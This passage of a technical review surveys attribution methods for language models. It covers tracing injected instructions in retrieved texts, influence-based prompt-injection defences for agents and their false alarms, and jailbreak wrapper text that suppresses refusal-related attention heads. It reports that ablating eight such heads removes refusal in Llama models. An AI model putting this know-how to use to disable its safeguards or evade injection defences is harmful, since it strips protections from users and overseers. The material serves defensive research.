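The recall of 0.77 is close to the maximum of about 0.82 that a perfect ranking would have achieved, because the method reported fewer passages than were malicious. Judging from the precision and recall, there were about a fifth more malicious passages than the method reported, probably because some copies of the instruction ran across two passages.

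The simplest method in the table gives the model one text at a time and checks how likely the output becomes. It did as well as TracLLM on injected instructions and nearly as well on false texts, in about a hundredth of the time. In these two experiments, a single malicious text was generally enough for the attack to work. The simple method should fail when an attack is spread over several texts that work only together, which is the reason to use the slower TracLLM.

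Wang and colleagues also argue that an attacker would struggle to evade the method. They prove that it finds every responsible text if K is at least the number of those texts and the output appears exactly when all of them are present, or exactly when at least one is. Under these conditions, a text that reliably causes the output would also be easy to trace. Real models do not follow such exact rules, and an investigator does not know the right K in advance, so the proof supports the method but does not guarantee that it will work in practice.

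Tracing of this kind cannot detect an attack, because it returns K texts whether or not any of them is malicious. For a correct answer, it would return the texts that support it, so someone must first notice that the output is wrong. *AttnTrace* (2025), which presents a later tracing method, also describes the task as forensic analysis after an attack.

### When a legitimate source looks like an attack

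Some recent defences use influence to detect attacks on agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or banking software. They measure how much each part of the input led the agent to propose an action. At each sensitive action, the system in *CausalArmor* (2026) removes the user's request and each outside text in turn to measure how much each one supported the action. If an outside text supported the action more than the user's request did, the system cleans that text before the agent continues. The system in *AttriGuard* (2026) checks whether the agent would still take the action if outside text had less control over it. The argument for both is that attackers can disguise their wording, so a defence should examine how a text affects the agent's behaviour.

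But an outside text can have a large influence for good reasons. If a user asks an agent to send money to Alice and the agent looks up her account number, that number has to influence the transfer, even though the user chose the recipient. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested whether this causes the defences to make mistakes. They wrote 24 pairs of cases in which the agent takes the same authorised action, but a detail such as the account number comes from the user in one case and from a legitimate tool in the other.

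They scored the pairs with a measure rebuilt from the published description of CausalArmor. Moving the detail to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs, with each of two scoring models. They also scored actions that the user had not authorised, such as sending the money to somebody else. These looked even more suspicious, so the measure does respond to attacks. On average, however, the harmless move shifted the score more than the change from an authorised to an unauthorised action. A threshold high enough to avoid every false alarm missed most of the unauthorised actions.

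The second system blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its final check was stricter with unauthorised actions, but 57.5% of the unauthorised runs passed automatically before reaching it, compared with 29.2% of the authorised runs.

These cases were artificial. The second system did better when Ahad and colleagues tested it with agents carrying out 14 tasks that were more natural, in which outside text contradicted the user. The unauthorised result occurred in 24.3% of runs without the defence and 2.9% with it. After an action was blocked, the agent sometimes found another way to do what the user had asked and sometimes never did it.

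## Attribution to internal features: can it predict where a model will fail?

Word scores show which words influence a model, but not how the model uses them. For example, defences against prompt injection can measure how much an outside text influenced an agent, but not whether the agent used the text as information or followed it as an instruction. The search for shortcuts has the same problem, because a high score on "Friday" may come from a rule about that word or a rule about days of the week, and only the second rule would also make the model fail on "Thursday".

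Attributing the output to units inside the model could help tell these cases apart. If a tester knew that "Friday" influenced the output through a unit that responds to every day of the week, they could predict failures on untested reviews.

### Heads, features and graphs

Attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, are the easiest units to study because they are part of a model's design. GPT-2 Small has 144, with 12 in each of its 12 layers. Eshuijs and colleagues traced actors' names through a few heads. But a single head, like a single neuron, can do several unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to label.

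A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the list of numbers at one point in the model, vᵢ is the direction for feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The error ε(x) is the part of x that the features don't capture, which was 1% to 15% of the variance in the reported experiments. Training penalises total activity as well as error, so most features are inactive on any given text. A person reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a label, such as "words associated with women".

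Researchers estimate the effect of switching a feature off with the same first-order formula as for word swaps, using the feature's activity in place of the word's embedding. Marks and colleagues found this estimate accurate except in the earliest layers, where it was too low, so they used a ten-step version based on integrated gradients.

In tests of grammar on Pythia-70M, a small language model, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance. Neurons were much less efficient, with about 1,500 needed to account for half of it. (The comparison flatters the features somewhat, because one error term can carry a lot of information.)

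In an attribution graph, each node is one such feature that is active on a particular prompt, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another. A reader can follow the arrows from the words of the prompt to the answer.

### One attack text with two opposite effects

In a chat model with safety training, one direction in the internal activity is strongly associated with refusing a request. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) traced this direction to the attention heads that contribute to it in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared each head's activity on harmless requests, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on the same harmful requests inside a successful jailbreak. About 10,000 attempted attacks produced only 378 usable pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

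In each model, about 20 heads contributed less to refusal under attack than on the plain harmful request, and a similar number contributed more. Yin and colleagues divided each head's activity among the input tokens. The words of the harmful request had about the same small effect on both groups. The text the attack wrapped around the request lowered activity in one group and raised it in the other, by about 1.5 standard deviations each. Because these effects are opposite, a score that measured only a word's total effect on refusal could be close to zero, and a tester would overlook the text that made the attack work.

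Some of this contrast is expected, because the researchers grouped the heads by whether the attack lowered or raised their activity. The new finding is that the wrapping text accounts for the shift.

Yin and colleagues also weakened the suppressed heads while giving the models plain harmful requests. Weakening just eight of these heads raised the share of requests that got past refusal from about zero to 95.0% for Llama-3 and 81.6% for Llama-2. Weakening about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing a few heads is therefore enough to disable refusal, although they do not claim that every real attack works this way.

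The other group suggests that a model can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. This representation is weaker under attack, with refusal-related activity in the middle layers 44% lower than on plain harmful requests for Llama-2 and 28% lower for Llama-3. Yin and colleagues still built a detector from such signals without any training. Its average F1 score over ten benchmarks was 0.888 on Llama-3-8B, slightly above the 0.880 of WildGuard, a model trained to detect harmful content, but only 0.752 on Llama-2-7B. The detector identifies harmful requests but does not predict which of them the model will fail to refuse.

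### Attribution graphs of jailbreaks

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, looked for signs of a successful attack in the whole graph. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat 30 pairs of prompts, each with one harmless prompt and one attack. Four of the attacks succeeded. The features came from transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. For each pair, the researchers computed four measures:

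- Deviation is the share of features without a match in the other graph.
- Suppression is the number of features that lost more than half their activity under attack.
- Emergence is the number of features that were active only under attack.
- Rerouting is the average relative change in the strength of the 20 strongest paths in the harmless graph.

A path's strength is the product of the weights on its arrows. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.4 give a strength of 0.2. If the attack reduces the second weight to 0.1, the strength falls to 0.05, a relative change of 0.75.

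| Measure | Correlation with attack success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 0.210 | 0.264 |
| Suppression | −0.127 | 0.503 |
| Emergence | 0.163 | 0.389 |
| Rerouting | 0.461 | 0.010 |

Only rerouting had a significant correlation, and that result is fragile because it rests on four successful attacks. It came mostly from one type of attack, which moves from a harmless topic to a harmful request through a linking idea. Among 11 attacks of this type, the four successes had rerouting scores of at least 0.88, while the seven failures scored 0.67 or less. However, Wagle and colleagues chose the cutoff after seeing the outcomes and could not confirm it on new data. In 500 further pairs, the harmless prompt and the attack were about unrelated topics, so their graphs had no paths in common to compare. Rerouting was therefore zero for every pair, including the 42 in which the attack succeeded.

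The researchers also tried to undo the four original successes by switching off the three features that each attack had activated most. The model did not start refusing again in any case, although the paper's abstract reports that targeted interventions improved robustness. The three features made up only about 15% of the newly emerged activity. Wagle and colleagues also point out that a very active feature may have little effect on the output, so choosing features by their estimated effect would have been a better test.

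The graphs covered at most the first ten of the model's 32 layers. Within those layers, the features reproduced the model's behaviour only with the error terms added back. Without the error terms, the predictions were almost nothing like the original ones, so the features probably missed much of the computation.

The result for suppression seems to contradict the attention-head study, which found that suppressing a few heads was enough to disable refusal. But Wagle and colleagues counted every feature that lost half its activity, whether or not it was related to safety. The attention-head study is stronger evidence because it used hundreds of successful attacks and its intervention changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

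Rerouting would have limited value for predicting failures even if the correlation held up, because computing it requires running the model on the attack, and a tester who has done that can read the model's answer directly.

### Finding the component behind a failure

An earlier method also starts from inputs that fool the model, but aims to find the component responsible. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, demonstrated it in 2024 on a small task, completing three-letter acronyms with GPT-2 Small. After "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", for example, the model should write "O". The method has four steps:

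1. Collect examples of the task and choose a measure of success, here the gap between the logit of the right letter and that of its closest rival.
2. Replace each head's activity with its activity on a different example. A large drop in the measure shows that the head matters for the task.
3. Use gradients to change the third word until the model gets its letter wrong.
4. Multiply each head's output by the weights that turn it into logits, to see which heads favoured the wrong letter.

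Step 2 identified three heads. Step 3 produced 1,000 failures. By the researchers' measure, words beginning with A were six times more likely in these failures than in the original data, and words beginning with S were three times more likely. Step 4 traced most of the error to one of the three heads, 10.10, which tended to favour Q when the answer was A or S.

This describes the fault more precisely than a word score could, but the attribution did not predict it. The search in step 3 had already found the weak letters, and a tester could probably have found them by running the model on ordinary acronyms and counting the errors for each letter. Head 10.10 was also one of the most important heads for doing the task correctly, so a large role in the errors is not surprising. The researchers did not try to repair the head, which would have tested whether it caused the failures.

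### Predicting failures before testing

*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) came closer to predicting where a model will fail. Its method, which does not use attribution, compares the directions that a model uses for two concepts and predicts failure when they are too similar.

The reasoning starts from the fact that a model has more features to store than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Suppose two concepts are active together, each with a strength of 1, and the cosine of the angle between their directions is 0.5. A later layer that measures the first concept along its own direction would get 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 instead of 1. In theory, a perfect decoder could correct for this overlap. Lu and colleagues argue that real models do so imperfectly, and score the risk for a combination of n directions as

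interference = maxᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

For two concepts, this is half the absolute cosine, so it is 0 at right angles and 0.25 at an angle of 60 degrees.

They tested the score on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They took one direction from the model's activity on "author of *1984*" and the other from its activity on "birth year of George Orwell". They kept only questions for which the model got both single steps right, so any failure came from combining the steps.

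In another test, the model had to recall facts in ten languages. The directions came from the English version of each question and from ordinary text in the other language, so the method could rank the questions by risk before anyone translated them.

The table shows how well the ranking put failures first, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A random order scores the overall failure rate. For Llama-3.2-3B, Dutch had the largest gain of the ten languages and Korean the smallest:

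| Task | Model | Random order | Ranked by interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions | OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-step questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

Across three models and ten languages, the ranking beat random order in 29 of 30 cases. The exception was Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, which was trained on a lot of Chinese data, may recall some facts directly in Chinese without combining an English fact with a language.

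Random order is an easy baseline to beat. Lu and colleagues made a harder comparison with small models trained on artificial commands such as "jump twice", where they knew all the training data. In 11 of 13 settings, interference correlated more strongly with errors than either the frequency of the concepts or how often they appeared together, though the correlations were modest (0.28 at most). For the language models, it would be useful to know whether interference predicts errors better than the model's confidence on the two single steps, which is also available before the combined question exists.

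The researchers first subtracted the average activity of each cluster of prompts, because prompts of the same type have similar internal activity, which obscures the angles of interest. Without this step, the ranking for two-step questions on Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.778, slightly worse than random order. The researchers also chose which layer to use by checking results on a tenth of the data, so a tester has to run some combined questions first but can then rank the rest without running them.

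These are the best results so far for predicting a model's failures from its internals. They concern failures to combine two things the model knows, and do not show whether the model depends on a word like "Friday".

### Switching off features that should not matter

Marks and colleagues used internal features to look for that kind of dependence. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so testing on similar data could not have revealed whether the classifier had learned profession or gender.

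The researchers computed which features contributed most to the classifier's accuracy on its training data and found 67. They read the texts that activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, and switched those off. They then tested the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
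|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off by judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features switched off using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons switched off using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

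Agreement of 50% would mean that the output was unrelated to gender. The original classifier was mostly detecting gender, and removing the suspicious features almost eliminated this. The repaired and retrained classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although the repair used no biographies of female professors or male nurses. Choosing features by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them using gender labels.

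The experiment supports the diagnosis as well as the repair, because the classifier failed on female professors and male nurses, as the features suggested it would. But Marks and colleagues had built the dataset around gender, so they knew what kind of feature to suspect. A blind version of the experiment would show whether features also help people find faults they do not expect. The method also requires a sparse autoencoder for the model, which takes a lot of computation to train.

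### Labels that mislead

The repair worked because the labels were good enough to act on, but labels can be wrong. A plausible label is weak evidence by itself, since features extracted from random networks can score about as well on standard measures of interpretability. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that a common procedure would label as reasoning because they are much more active on written-out reasoning than on ordinary web text. They took the top 100 features from each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

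They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into web text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the combination. These figures include small effects and count each feature by its strongest response across several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations the paper reports in most detail, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect, which is still a lot for features that are supposed to track reasoning.

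For 248 of the remaining features, a language model wrote two kinds of counterexample in up to ten rounds: non-reasoning text that activated the feature, and rewordings of real reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 features passed this test. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test is strict, and running it on features with undisputed meanings would show how often it rejects a correct label.

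Ma and colleagues offer an explanation based on the penalty that keeps most features inactive. In a simplified model, the penalty reduces every feature's activity by a fixed amount, or to zero if the activity was smaller than that. Suppose the word "wait" always adds 1 along a single direction. The content of the reasoning also has a total size of 1, but it varies from text to text and is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 on each. If the fixed amount is 0.3, "wait" keeps a value of 0.7 and nearly all the content disappears. Ma and colleagues did not rule out that the language model still represents reasoning across many features at once.

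A bias towards surface cues does less harm in a search for shortcuts, because many shortcuts are surface cues. A developer would want to remove a feature that responds only to "she" and "her" from the profession classifier. The bias is more dangerous when someone cites an active "reasoning" feature as evidence that a model has not used a shortcut, since the feature may be responding to the phrase "Let's break down". An easy way to check is to insert the words that most strongly activate the feature into unrelated text and see whether it still activates.
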